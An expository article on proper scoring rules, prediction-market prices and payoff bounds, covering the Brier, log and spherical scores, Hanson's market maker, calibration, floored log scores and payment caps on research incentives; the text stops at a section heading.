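# Scoring rules and payoff bounds in forecasting and prediction markets

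## Scores, contracts and the different things that can be bounded

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of no rain. Someone who wants such forecasts can pay for them in two main ways. One is to wait for the outcome and set each forecaster's payment with a formula that compares the outcome with the stated probabilities. The other is to open a market in contracts whose value depends on the outcome and let the forecasters trade.

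Scoring rules came out of meteorology, where Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950, and economists later used them to draw out people's beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, mention two public forecasting sites that use scoring rules to grade their users, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus. Markets built for forecasting came later than the rules. The Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade on American elections, opened in 1988.

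Either way, somebody can win or lose money or points, and the designer has to decide how much.

### Scoring rules and honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probabilistic forecast and the actual outcome into a number, for use as a grade or a payment. The obvious formula, which pays in proportion to the probability the forecaster placed on what happened, fails. *Incentivizing Truthful Forecasting with Proper Scoring Rules* (Roth, 2024) shows why with an election between candidates A and B. The forecaster reports a probability *p* that A will win and receives *p* dollars if A wins and 1 − *p* dollars if B wins.

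Suppose she believes that A has a 60% chance. If she reports 60%, she expects 0.6 × $0.60 + 0.4 × $0.40, or 52 cents. If she reports 100%, she expects 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $0, or 60 cents. Anyone whose belief is above 50% expects to earn the most by reporting 100%, so the buyer of the forecast cannot tell a forecaster who thinks 51% from one who thinks 99%.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is a penalty, so lower is better. Here is what the same forecaster, still believing 60%, can expect under each rule:

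| Her report | Average payment, proportional rule | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60% | $0.52 | 0.24 |
| 80% | $0.56 | 0.28 |
| 100% | $0.60 | 0.40 |

The forecaster's average Brier penalty is 0.24 plus the square of the difference between her report and her belief, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Let S(*p*, *q*) be the expected penalty for a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p*. The rule is proper if S(*q*, *q*) ≤ S(*p*, *q*) for every *p* and *q*, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *p* = *q*. Some papers, including Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), treat scores as rewards and reverse the inequality. The choice makes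 no substantive difference, but confusing the two conventions is a common way to misread a table of results.

Paying a flat dollar for naming the winner is a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who thinks A is more likely can do no better than name A. It is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who gives A a 51% chance and one who gives it a 99% chance both name A. The Brier score and the log score are strictly proper. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero.

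Properness guarantees honesty from a forecaster who wants the highest expected payment and has no other stake in the event. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, states the condition as risk neutrality, meaning that a sure 50 cents and an even chance of a dollar must be worth the same to her. More than one rule is proper, so someone has to choose which kinds of error to penalize most. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will beat everyone else in the long run under any strictly proper rule, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the ranking of two imperfect forecasters can reverse when the rule changes, however much data there is.

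### Binary contracts and their prices

A binary contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If a trader buys a $1 contract at 20 cents, she can lose at most 20 cents or gain at most 80, and the seller can lose at most 80 cents or gain at most 20. Both know their worst case before they trade. They settle at resolution, the official decision on what happened.

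At 20 cents the bet is fair if the event has a 20% chance, because the buyer gains 80 cents one time in five and loses 20 cents the other four. A trader who believes the chance is 30% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so she has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. A trader who believes it is 10% has the same reason to sell. The price settles where buying and selling balance, which is why people read it as a probability. The Congressional Research Service writes in *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* that in a liquid market for American event contracts, a price of $0.60 commonly represents a 60% chance.

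Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that nobody had shown a market's price to be the average of what its traders believe. In his model, traders are risk-neutral, and each spends a fixed budget on whichever side looks underpriced. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, a price of 20 cents means only that 20% of traders put the chance above 20%. Their average belief could lie anywhere between 4% and 36% (for a price *p*, between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*²). His real example was a contract on the removal of Saddam Hussein by June 2003, which stood at 75 cents in October 2002. On his assumptions, the average belief was between about 56% and 94%. The price also doesn't show how much traders disagree. A price of 50 cents could come from traders who all put the chance near 50%, or from traders split between near-certainty of yes and near-certainty of no.

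Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) answered Manski in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* with a model of cautious traders. These traders have logarithmic utility, so an extra dollar is worth less to them the richer they are. Each buys in proportion to the gap between her belief and the price, rather than staking everything on a small disagreement. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price exactly equals the average belief. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried other attitudes to risk, with beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price usually stayed within about a point of the average. The gap was largest when traders were risk-neutral, as in Manski's model.

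That seems a good enough answer for mid-range prices in ordinary conditions. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) lists the practical frictions that remain: fees, thin trading, the spread between buying and selling prices, and traders big enough to move the market. An average belief can also be wrong.

Some contracts allow partial payouts. The Iowa markets have also sold one that pays $1 multiplied by a candidate's share of the vote, so a 47% share pays 47 cents. Traders read its price as a forecast of the vote share, not as the probability of a win.

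### Four places to put a limit

A payoff bound is a limit on how much a forecaster, trader or market operator can gain or lose. Calling a forecasting scheme "bounded" is ambiguous without saying whose payoff is limited and whether the limit applies to gains, losses or both. The quantity people are forecasting may also have a maximum, which is easy to confuse with a payoff bound.

A forecaster's Brier penalty on a yes-or-no question is at most 1, even if they gave 0% to an event that then happened. (Gneiting and Raftery add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so the maximum in their version is 2.) The log score has no lower bound. In natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave 1% to what happened scores −4.6, one who gave 0.1% scores −6.9, and one who gave 0% scores minus infinity.

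The limit on a contract's payout applies to each contract separately. A trader who buys 10,000 contracts at 20 cents each risks $2,000 and can gain $8,000. The size of her account and any cap on holdings limit how much she can risk and gain in total.

A market's operator can face unlimited losses even when the payout on each contract is capped. An exchange that only matches buyers with sellers avoids this risk because it holds no position and pays the winners with the losers' money. An automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell at prices set by a formula, takes the other side of every trade and so can lose money. Suppose it sold as many contracts as people wanted at a fixed 20 cents, each paying $1 if an event happened. If the event did happen, it would lose 80 cents per contract, so its total loss would grow without limit as it sold more.

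Hanson designed an automated market maker around the log score, called the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Traders can lose without limit, but the operator's loss is bounded. Each trader moves the market's probability to a new value and, at resolution, receives the score of that value minus the score of the one she replaced.

Suppose one unit of log score is worth $100 and the market opens at 50%. One trader moves the probability down to 2%, another moves it up to 98%, and the event happens. The first trader loses $322, the second gains $389, and the operator pays the $67 difference. The intermediate moves cancel, so the operator's loss depends only on the opening and final probabilities of the outcome that occurs. The maximum loss is $69, reached when that final probability is 100%. A trader's loss has no limit. The first trader would have lost $621 by moving the probability to 0.1%,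 or $1,312 by moving it to one in a million, and the operator's maximum would still be $69. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) gives the operator's general limit as *b* ln(*n*), where *b* is the dollar value of a unit of score and *n* is the number of possible outcomes, for a market that opens with all outcomes equally likely.

The quantity being forecast may also be bounded. A vote share cannot pass 100%, but inflation, deaths and damages in dollars have no such limit. Angelini studied contracts on monthly US inflation at Kalshi, an American exchange, where separate $1 contracts cover inflation above 0.2%, above 0.3%, above 0.4% and so on. The difference between neighbouring prices gives the implied chance of inflation between the two thresholds. If "above 0.3%" costs 40 cents and "above 0.4%" costs 15, that chance is 25%. Prices give no such breakdown above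 the highest threshold, because a contract on inflation above 0.4%, for example, pays $1 whether inflation is 0.5% or 5%. To calculate an average forecast, Angelini had to assume a typical value for inflation above the highest threshold, and the assumption affects the answer when much of the probability lies there.

Bounded scores at individual thresholds can add up to an unbounded score. The continuous ranked probability score, which meteorologists favour for quantities such as temperature, is the integral of the Brier scores at every possible threshold. The penalty at each threshold is at most 1. But if a forecaster names one number with certainty, the total penalty is the distance between that number and the outcome, which has no limit if the outcome has none.

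### Three kinds of outlier

"Outlier" needs the same care because it can mean an extreme outcome (such as a month of 5% inflation), an extreme forecast (a probability close to 0% or 100%), or a forecaster whose forecasts are far from the others'.

How extreme a forecast is doesn't determine how far it is from the group. If ten people all say 1%, every forecast is extreme and nobody is far from the group. If nine say 1% and the tenth says 50%, the tenth is far from the group but has made the least extreme forecast possible. Neither case requires an unusual event to occur.

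The tenth person's influence depends on the pooling method, the rule for combining several people's probabilities into one. The simple average of those ten forecasts is 5.9%. A market gives more weight to people who stake more money. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a benchmark in which each trader buys in proportion to her disagreement with the price, so the price equals the average belief weighted by how heavily each trader stakes. If the tenth person stakes ten times as heavily as each of the others, the price is about 27%. Limiting the score or the payout would not by itself determine whether she deserves that weight.

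### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the example of a forecaster who is calibrated if it snows on 90% of the days that she gave a 90% chance of snow, and likewise for every other probability she states. Calibration is the most common test of a forecaster or a market, but a forecaster who knows almost nothing can pass it.

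In a town where it rains on 30% of days, one forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every morning. Another gives 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her average Brier score is also better, at 0.09 against 0.21 for the first.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed that a calibration check can fail to distinguish an ideal forecaster from worse ones. They simulated 10,000 rounds in which the outcome was a visible daily signal plus random noise. The ideal forecaster used the signal. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time, and two others used the signal but distorted it. All four passed the standard check,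 which tests whether outcomes fall evenly across the range of each forecast. Gneiting and his colleagues therefore recommend comparing calibrated forecasters on sharpness as well, meaning how narrow a range of outcomes their forecasts concentrate on.

Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, criticizes studies that judge prediction markets by calibration alone. In a sport without draws, a market that gave every team a 50% chance in every game would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A market that gave one team a 100% chance in each game, and was wrong in 1% of games, would be less well calibrated but far more informative. Decker prefers the Brier score for this reason, and it ranks the two markets sensibly, at 0.25 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The log score reverses the order, with an average of −0.69 a game for the useless market and minus infinity for the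 informative one, because in 1% of games the actual result had been given a probability of zero.

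## How scoring rules punish confident mistakes

The Brier and log scores rank Decker's two markets differently because in some games the confident market gave the actual result a 0% chance. Each such game adds 1 to the total Brier penalty and an infinite amount to the total log penalty. Both rules are strictly proper, so being proper doesn't determine which penalty is right. The choice depends on how heavily a rule should penalize wrong forecasts near 0% or 100%.

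### The formulas, and why honesty is optimal

Let *p* be the probability a forecaster reports for an event. The table shows each rule as a penalty, so the log score appears with its sign reversed. In the less common spherical score, *r* stands for √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

| Rule | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − *p*)² | *p*² | 1 |
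| Log | −ln *p* | −ln(1 − *p*) | No limit |
| Spherical | 1 − *p*/*r* | 1 − (1 − *p*)/*r* | 1 |

*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) gives the spherical score in its usual form, as a reward between 0 and 1. The table shows 1 minus that reward.

Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*. Her expected Brier penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Her report has no effect on the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

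Her expected log penalty is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is negative when her report *p* is below her belief *q* and positive when it is above. Her expected penalty is therefore lowest only at *p* = *q*.

The proof for the spherical score is geometric. Her belief is an arrow from the origin to (*q*, 1 − *q*), and her report is an arrow from the origin to (*p*, 1 − *p*), rescaled to length 1. Her expected reward is the length of the belief arrow measured along the report arrow. That length is greatest when the two arrows point the same way, which again means *p* = *q*.

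### One convex function behind each rule

Let *G*(*q*) be the expected reward, under any proper rule, of someone who believes *q* and reports it, where a reward is a penalty with the sign reversed. For any fixed report, the expected reward is a straight line in *q*, because it is *q* times one number plus (1 − *q*) times another. No report beats the honest one under a proper rule, so *G* is the highest of these lines at every *q*. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards, which makes *G* a convex function.

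The construction also works in the other direction. Take any convex function *G* and draw its tangent at the reported probability *p*. Pay the forecaster the height of the tangent at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it does not:

- reward if the event happens: *G*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*G*′(*p*)
- reward if it does not: *G*(*p*) − *p* *G*′(*p*)

Someone who believes *q* then expects a score equal to the height of that tangent at *q*. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so she cannot expect more than *G*(*q*), and she expects that score if she reports *q*. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report has a lower expected score, so the rule is strictly proper.

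McCarthy published a version of this result in 1956, and Savage published another in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery made Savage's version rigorous and extended the result from finite lists of outcomes to general outcomes, such as temperatures. They allow the slope of *G* to be infinite at 0 and 1; otherwise the theorem would exclude the log score.

The more sharply *G* bends, the larger the expected penalty for a small error. MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* that this penalty is roughly half the curvature (the second derivative of *G*) times the square of the error.

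| Rule | *G*(*q*) | Curvature at 50% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −*q*(1 − *q*) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log | *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*) | 4 | 101 | 1,001 |
| Spherical | √(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²) − 1 | 2.8 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

The Brier score penalizes an error of one percentage point equally at every probability, while the log score penalizes it far more near 0% and 100%. The spherical score is most sensitive to errors near 50%, and MacKay suggests it for finely balanced questions, such as telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one.

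### A penalty as a sum over decisions

The curvature also has a practical meaning. Suppose a town below a dam has to decide whether to evacuate. Let the loss be *c* for a needless evacuation and 1 − *c* for a missed dam failure, scaled so that they add up to 1. If the chance of failure is *q*, the expected loss is (1 − *c*)*q* for staying and *c*(1 − *q*) for leaving. Leaving has the lower expected loss whenever *q* is greater than *c*, so *c* is the town's decision threshold. The ratio of the false-alarm loss to the missed-event loss is *c*/(1 − *c*), as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) also sets out. A town with a threshold of 1% regards a missed failure as 99 times as bad as a needless evacuation.

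Now imagine users with every threshold between 0 and 1, all acting on the same forecast *p*, and let *w*(*c*) be the weight on users with threshold *c*. If the event happens, everyone whose threshold was above *p* failed to act and loses 1 − *c*. If it doesn't happen, everyone whose threshold was below *p* acted needlessly and loses *c*. The weighted totals are:

- penalty if the event happens: ∫ (1 − *c*) *w*(*c*) d*c*, from *p* to 1
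- penalty if it does not: ∫ *c* *w*(*c*) d*c*, from 0 to *p*

Schervish proved in 1989 that every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has this form, apart from some technical conditions at the endpoints. The weight *w* is the curvature of *G*. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, (1 − *p*)² and *p*². A weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) turns the first integral into ∫ d*c*/*c* from *p* to 1, which is −ln *p*, and the second into −ln(1 − *p*).

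A forecaster who reports 0% for an event that happens receives a penalty equal to the first of the two integrals, taken from 0 to 1. One who reports 100% for an event that fails to happen receives the second, taken over the same range. Since (1 − *c*) + *c* = 1, these two worst penalties add up to the total weight, ∫ *w*(*c*) d*c*, so a proper rule of this form is bounded exactly when its total weight is finite. The Brier rule has a total weight of 2, and each of its worst penalties is 1. The log weight has no finite total, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes.

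Many rules lie between the log score and the Brier score. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, use a family of weights from Buja and colleagues, *c*^(α−1) × (1 − *c*)^(β−1). Setting α and β to 0 gives the log score, and setting both to 1 gives half the Brier score, which ranks forecasters the same way as the full score. When α and β are both above zero, the total weight is finite and the penalty is bounded, so the log score lies just outside the bounded rules. With both at one half, the weight still rises without limit towards 0% and 100%, but the worst penalty is only about 1.57.

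A rule can also limit the loss from only one kind of error. MacKay describes a payment for an earthquake forecaster who reports a probability *p*. She receives 1 − *p* whatever happens, plus ln *p*, a negative number, if there is an earthquake. This rule's weight is 1/*c*, which is large near 0% and moderate near 100%. She can lose at most 1 through a false alarm, but her loss for a missed earthquake has no limit. If she raises her report from one in a million to one in ten, she gives up almost a tenth of her normal payment, but if there is an earthquake, the logarithmic part costs her 2.3 instead of 13.8.

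The log penalty is infinite because of users who would act on extremely low probabilities. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that the log score spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a missed event is than a false alarm. Users with a ratio between 10 and 100 have a total weight of about 2.3, and so does every further tenfold range, without end. A forecast of 0% fails all of these users when the event happens. Under the Brier score, all users with a ratio above 99 share 1% of the total weight, so a town that would evacuate at a risk of one in 10,000 has almost no influence on the score.

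### Overestimating and underestimating a small risk

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. Her expected Brier penalty is higher than if she had said 0.1% by 0.009², or 0.000081. Her expected log penalty is higher by 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99), which is −0.0023 + 0.0090, or about 0.0067. The second row of the table swaps the true chance and the forecast.

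| Truth | Forecast | Excess Brier penalty | Excess log penalty | Excess spherical penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 | 0.000041 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 | 0.000041 |

Penalties can be compared within a column but not across columns, because anyone can multiply a rule by a constant without changing the incentive to report honestly. The Brier penalty is the same in both directions, but the log penalty doubles when the forecaster underestimates the risk. Saying 50.9% when the truth is 50% incurs the same Brier penalty, 0.000081, but its log penalty is 0.00016, about a fortieth of the log penalty for saying 1% when the truth is 0.1%.

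The doubling occurs because the log score weights the largest losses more heavily when the forecast is too low. In both rows, the forecast changes the decisions only of people with thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, and each loses, on average, the difference between her threshold and the true probability. When the forecast is too high, the largest losses fall on people with thresholds near 1%, where the log weight is about 101. When it is too low, they fall on people with thresholds near 0.1%, where the weight is about 1,001.

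*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) proves that when two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the log score ranks the more uncertain forecast higher, the spherical score ranks the less uncertain one higher, and the Brier score ranks them equally. If the true probability is 10%, the log score's penalty is 0.021 for a forecast of 5% and 0.011 for a forecast of 15%. The spherical score's penalties are 0.0015 and 0.0019.

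These are averages over many questions. In an actual record, the penalty for underestimating a rare event comes all at once, when the event happens. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to the actual outcome on every ordinary question, and a rival gives 75%. On one other question, the first forecaster gives the actual outcome a one-in-a-million chance, while the rival gives it 75% as usual. Under the Brier score, the first forecaster needs 42 ordinary questions to recover what she lost to the rival on that question. Under the log score, she needs 210, and no number would be enough if she had given the outcome a probability of exactly zero.

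Merkle and Steyvers found something similar in real forecasts when they ranked ten people, who had all answered the same 21 questions about world events, under several scoring rules. One forecaster came third under the Brier score and last under the log score, because some of that person's extreme forecasts were wrong. Another rose from fourth to first. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, though with so few people and questions, a few bad misses could reorder the whole ranking.

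Bickel, by contrast, found that the log score and the Brier score (which he calls quadratic) ranked students in almost the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.99. He rescored five years of multiple-choice exams in which 1,030 Stanford students had to give a probability for each of four answers. The exams were graded with the log score, so the students had good reason to avoid giving any answer a probability of zero. The two studies are consistent if the choice of rule matters mainly when people make extreme forecasts and get them wrong.

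### Selten's objections to the log score

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, argued for the Brier score and against the log score. In his argument for the Brier score, he treats the expected excess penalty as a distance between a forecast and the truth, and adds a premise he calls neutrality. If two theories give different probabilities, believing the first when the second is true should be exactly as serious as believing the second when the first is true. The log score fails this test, as the figures of 0.0067 and 0.0141 show. Selten proved that only the quadratic rule passes it. Bickel reports that Savage had already shown in 1971 that no other rule has symmetric losses for yes-or-no events.

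Selten also objected that the log score is hypersensitive near zero. He argued that using it means accepting the value judgement that small differences between small probabilities matter a great deal, and that giving zero to something very improbable but possible is an "unforgivable sin". A single infinite penalty also makes the total infinite regardless of the other forecasts, so a forecaster who wrongly says 0% on one question in a thousand gets the same total as one who does so on every question.

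The neutrality premise is hard to accept for anyone who thinks of the penalty as a sum over decisions. The penalty is the same for both directions of error, for every pair of probabilities, only if *w* is constant. As the higher probability varies, the two penalties stay equal only if the weight there always matches the average weight between the two probabilities, which requires a constant weight. But a constant weight is a value judgement too, because it puts half the total on users who would rather miss the event than suffer a false alarm. Only 1% goes to users for whom a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the people below the dam have no reason to want a constant weight.

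The hypersensitivity objection is stronger. Forecasters would need tens of thousands of comparable cases to tell from experience whether a risk is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, and most never see that many. If their very small probabilities are mostly guesswork, the log score ranks them partly on guesswork. The objection about erased records is mathematically correct, but it applies only to forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

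### The case for the log score

One argument for the log score is that a score should depend only on the probability given to what happened. To illustrate this, MacKay imagines a football match in which Brazil beats Ghana. One person had given 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss. Another had given 55%, 45% and 0%. The second person gave the actual result a higher probability, but the first has the better Brier score because the rule also penalizes the second person's 45% for a draw. The penalties are 0.19 and 0.20 in MacKay's version, which halves the sum of squares. When there are more than two outcomes, the log score is the only proper rule that depends only on the probability of the actual outcome, a result Bickel credits to Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

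This argument doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, whatever its merits for football. With only two outcomes, the probability of the actual outcome determines the probability of the other, so the Brier score has the property too.

An argument from likelihood supports the log score. The chance of several independent events all happening is the product of their probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. So a forecaster's total log score is the same whether the events are scored one at a time or as a single combined event. The difference between two forecasters' totals is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the whole record. By Bayes' rule, that ratio is the factor by which the record should change anyone's relative trust in them. On this view, the infinite penalty is correct because a theory that gives zero probability to something that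 happens is false. A defender of Selten could fairly reply that people round their forecasts, and that one careless zero doesn't refute the rest of a person's judgement.

Supporters of the log score also point to small probabilities. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it one chance in 1,000 and another gave it one in 1,000,000. Their Brier penalties are almost identical, at 0.998001 and 0.999998, although the first forecaster gave the event a thousand times the probability. Their log penalties are 6.9 and 13.8. A bookmaker offering fair odds would have to pay out about a thousand times as much on each dollar staked using the second forecast as using the first.

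The premise that the two forecasts should score differently doesn't require an unlimited penalty. The bounded rule with α and β at one half separates them by about 0.06, out of a worst penalty of 1.57, and the Brier score separates them by 0.002 out of 1. The log score needs the stronger premise that every further tenfold error deserves the same extra penalty, however small the probabilities have become. Someone with a real decision to make about a one-in-a-million chance may accept that premise, but it has no use when a forecast's users never act on a chance below 5%.

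### Putting a limit on the log score

People who want the log score's sensitivity without its infinite penalties often put a floor under the probability it uses. If the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability below some small number ε, the floored rule uses ε instead, so the penalty never exceeds −ln ε. MacKay warns that a nonlinear function of a proper score is generally improper, and a floor is nonlinear. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a language model to forecast, gives a counterexample showing that the rule with a floor of 0.1% is improper.

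In the example, the forecaster believes the probability is *q*, which is below the floor ε. If the event happens, her penalty is −ln ε whether she reported *q* or 0%. If it does not happen, her penalty is −ln(1 − *q*) if she reported *q* and zero if she reported 0%. Reporting 0% is therefore better, whatever her exact belief.

A forecaster whose belief *q* is above the floor ε can still have a lower expected penalty by reporting 0% than by reporting *q*. Reporting 0% has an expected penalty of −*q* ln ε. Reporting *q* has an expected penalty of −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), and the second term is close to *q* when *q* is small. Reporting 0% is therefore better when −*q* ln ε is less than about −*q* ln *q* + *q*. Dividing by *q* and rearranging gives ln(*q*/ε) < 1, or *q* < *e*ε ≈ 2.7ε.

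With a floor of 0.1%, anyone who believes the chance is below about 0.27% minimizes their expected penalty by reporting zero. At a belief of 0.2%, the expected penalty is 0.0144 for an honest report and 0.0138 for a report of zero. The gain is small, but every forecaster in that range has the same incentive, so the buyer loses the information about rare events that the log score was chosen to provide.

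The floor fails because it changes only one of the two probabilities. A forecaster who reports 0% is scored on a probability of ε if the event happens and 1 if it does not, so the two probabilities add up to more than 1.

Restricting the allowed reports avoids this. Suppose forecasters may report only probabilities between *a* and 1 − *a*. For a report *p* and a belief *q*, the slope of the expected log penalty is still (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the penalty falls until the report reaches the belief and rises afterwards. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting their belief if it lies in the allowed range, and the nearer end of the range if it doesn't. The largest possible penalty is −ln *a*. MacKay mentions a looser restriction, known as Cromwell's rule, which forbids only 0% and 100%. It prevents infinite penalties but sets no maximum, since a forecaster can still report one in a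 trillion.

An organiser can get the same effect by accepting any report and moving it to the nearest allowed value before scoring, if both probabilities move. A report of 0% then counts as *a* for the event and 1 − *a* against it. Apart from a constant, the resulting rule is the log score with no weight on thresholds below *a* or above 1 − *a*. It is proper on the full range, but not strictly proper, because reports of 0.01% and 0.05% receive the same score when *a* is 0.1%.

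The choice of *a* determines which users the score ignores. Flores and colleagues propose scores that average only over a plausible range of thresholds, responding to Assel and colleagues' objection that the ordinary Brier score includes thresholds no clinician would use. For a decision such as a lymph node biopsy, the relevant range might be 5% to 20%. A town below a dam needs a much lower limit, but the maximum penalty grows slowly as the limit falls. It is 4.6 when *a* is 1%, 6.9 when *a* is 0.1%, and 13.8 when *a* is one in a million.

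## What a limit on payments does to effort and honesty

A sponsor with a fixed budget has to limit payments, whichever scoring rule it chooses. Suppose it can pay a forecaster anything from $0 to $100. Multiplying a proper rule by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which report has the highest expected payment, so the sponsor can rescale any bounded rule to fit this range. The Brier score becomes a payment of $100 × (1 − penalty). The log score also fits if the sponsor restricts the reports. If forecasters must stay between 0.1% and 99.9%, the best and worst penalties are 6.9 apart, so one unit of log score is worth about $14.50.

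Scaling down a scoring rule's payments also reduces the reward for improving a forecast. Research takes time, and a forecaster will do it only if it raises her expected payment by more than her time is worth. Cutting every payment to a tenth of its size cuts that increase to a tenth as well.

### The rule that pays most for research

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, looked for the proper scoring rule with scores between 0 and 1 that most rewards effort. In their model, everyone knows the starting probability, called the prior, and the forecaster chooses whether to do research. Research moves her probability up or down, but her probabilities after research average out to the prior. The reward for effort is her expected score with research minus her expected score without it.

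If the prior is 50%, the best rule for encouraging research pays a forecaster $100 for naming the right outcome and nothing otherwise. Suppose research will move her forecast to either 25% or 75%, with equal chances. She expects $50 without the research and $75 with it, so it raises her expected payment by $25. Under the Brier payment, she expects $75 without the research and $81.25 with it, an increase of only $6.25.

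For other priors, the best rule has the forecaster choose between two bets at the odds the prior implies. With a prior of 1%, she receives $100 if she says "higher" and the event happens, or $1.01 if she says "lower" and it does not. Without research, both bets are worth $1 on average, so she gains nothing by guessing. In general, if μ is the prior and *r* is her probability after research, the reward for effort, as a share of the maximum payment, is the average of max(*r* − μ, 0) divided by the larger of μ and 1 − μ.

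The table gives the reward for research in three cases. In the third case, the prior is 1%, and research raises the probability to 5% about 18% of the time and lowers it to 0.1% otherwise.

| Rule, scaled to pay $0 to $100 | 50% to 25% or 75% | 50% to 45% or 55% | 1% to 0.1% or 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for that prior | $25.00 | $5.00 | $0.74 |
| Brier | $6.25 | $0.25 | $0.04 |
| Log, reports from 1% to 99% | $2.85 | $0.11 | $0.17 |
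| Log, reports from 0.1% to 99.9% | $1.89 | $0.07 | $0.19 |

The log score does worse than the Brier score on even-odds questions because most of its payment range covers rare, very confident mistakes. On the rare event, it does about five times better than the Brier score.

An honest forecaster's expected reward, plotted against the forecaster's probability, is a convex curve *G*. The expected reward for research is the average height of *G* at the probabilities the forecaster might hold afterward, minus its height at the prior. A payment cap limits how much *G* can bend in total. The curve rises fastest on both sides of the prior if all the bending happens there, so the best rule has a V-shaped curve with its point at the prior. The Brier curve bends evenly, so much of its payment range rewards finer distinctions, such as between 80% and 85%.

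Under the V-shaped rule, the sponsor learns only whether the forecaster's probability is above or below the prior. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule restores the incentive to report the exact probability. That incentive is small, however. With a mixture of 90% V-shaped rule and 10% Brier rule, the research in the first column is still worth about $23, but someone who believes 75% and reports 60% loses only 23 cents on average.

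The sponsor also has to know the prior. If it pays $100 for naming the likelier outcome when the real question is whether the probability is 0.1% or 5%, everyone answers "no" with or without research, so the reward for effort is zero. Under the Brier score, the reward for effort is the variance of the research results, which is positive whenever research can change the forecast. Li and colleagues prove that if the best rule's reward is a share *c* of the maximum payment, the Brier reward is at least *c*². No single rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32*c*². This worst-case result, with its large constant, is consistent with the log score's advantage on rare events.

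No scoring rule can overcome the cap when the event is unlikely. If the prior is 1% and the maximum payment is $100, research that settles the question completely is worth at most $1 by the formula above. To make $500 of work worthwhile, the sponsor would have to be prepared to pay at least $50,000, although it would pay only about $1,000 on average.

Asking several questions under one cap can strengthen the incentive to do research. Suppose one piece of research covers ten even-odds questions and has an independent 10% chance of settling each. If the sponsor averages ten separate scores, each using the best rule, doing the research raises the forecaster's expected payment by $5. If she can instead choose one question to be paid on, it raises her expected payment by about $33, because she has a 65% chance of learning at least one answer. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Scoring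 Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, study the harder case in which each question needs its own work. They prove that one of two simple schemes always comes within a constant factor of the best possible. The first adds up separate scores and limits the total to the cap. The second pays the full amount allowed by the cap to anyone whose reports pass a threshold, and nothing to anyone else.

### Cautious forecasters

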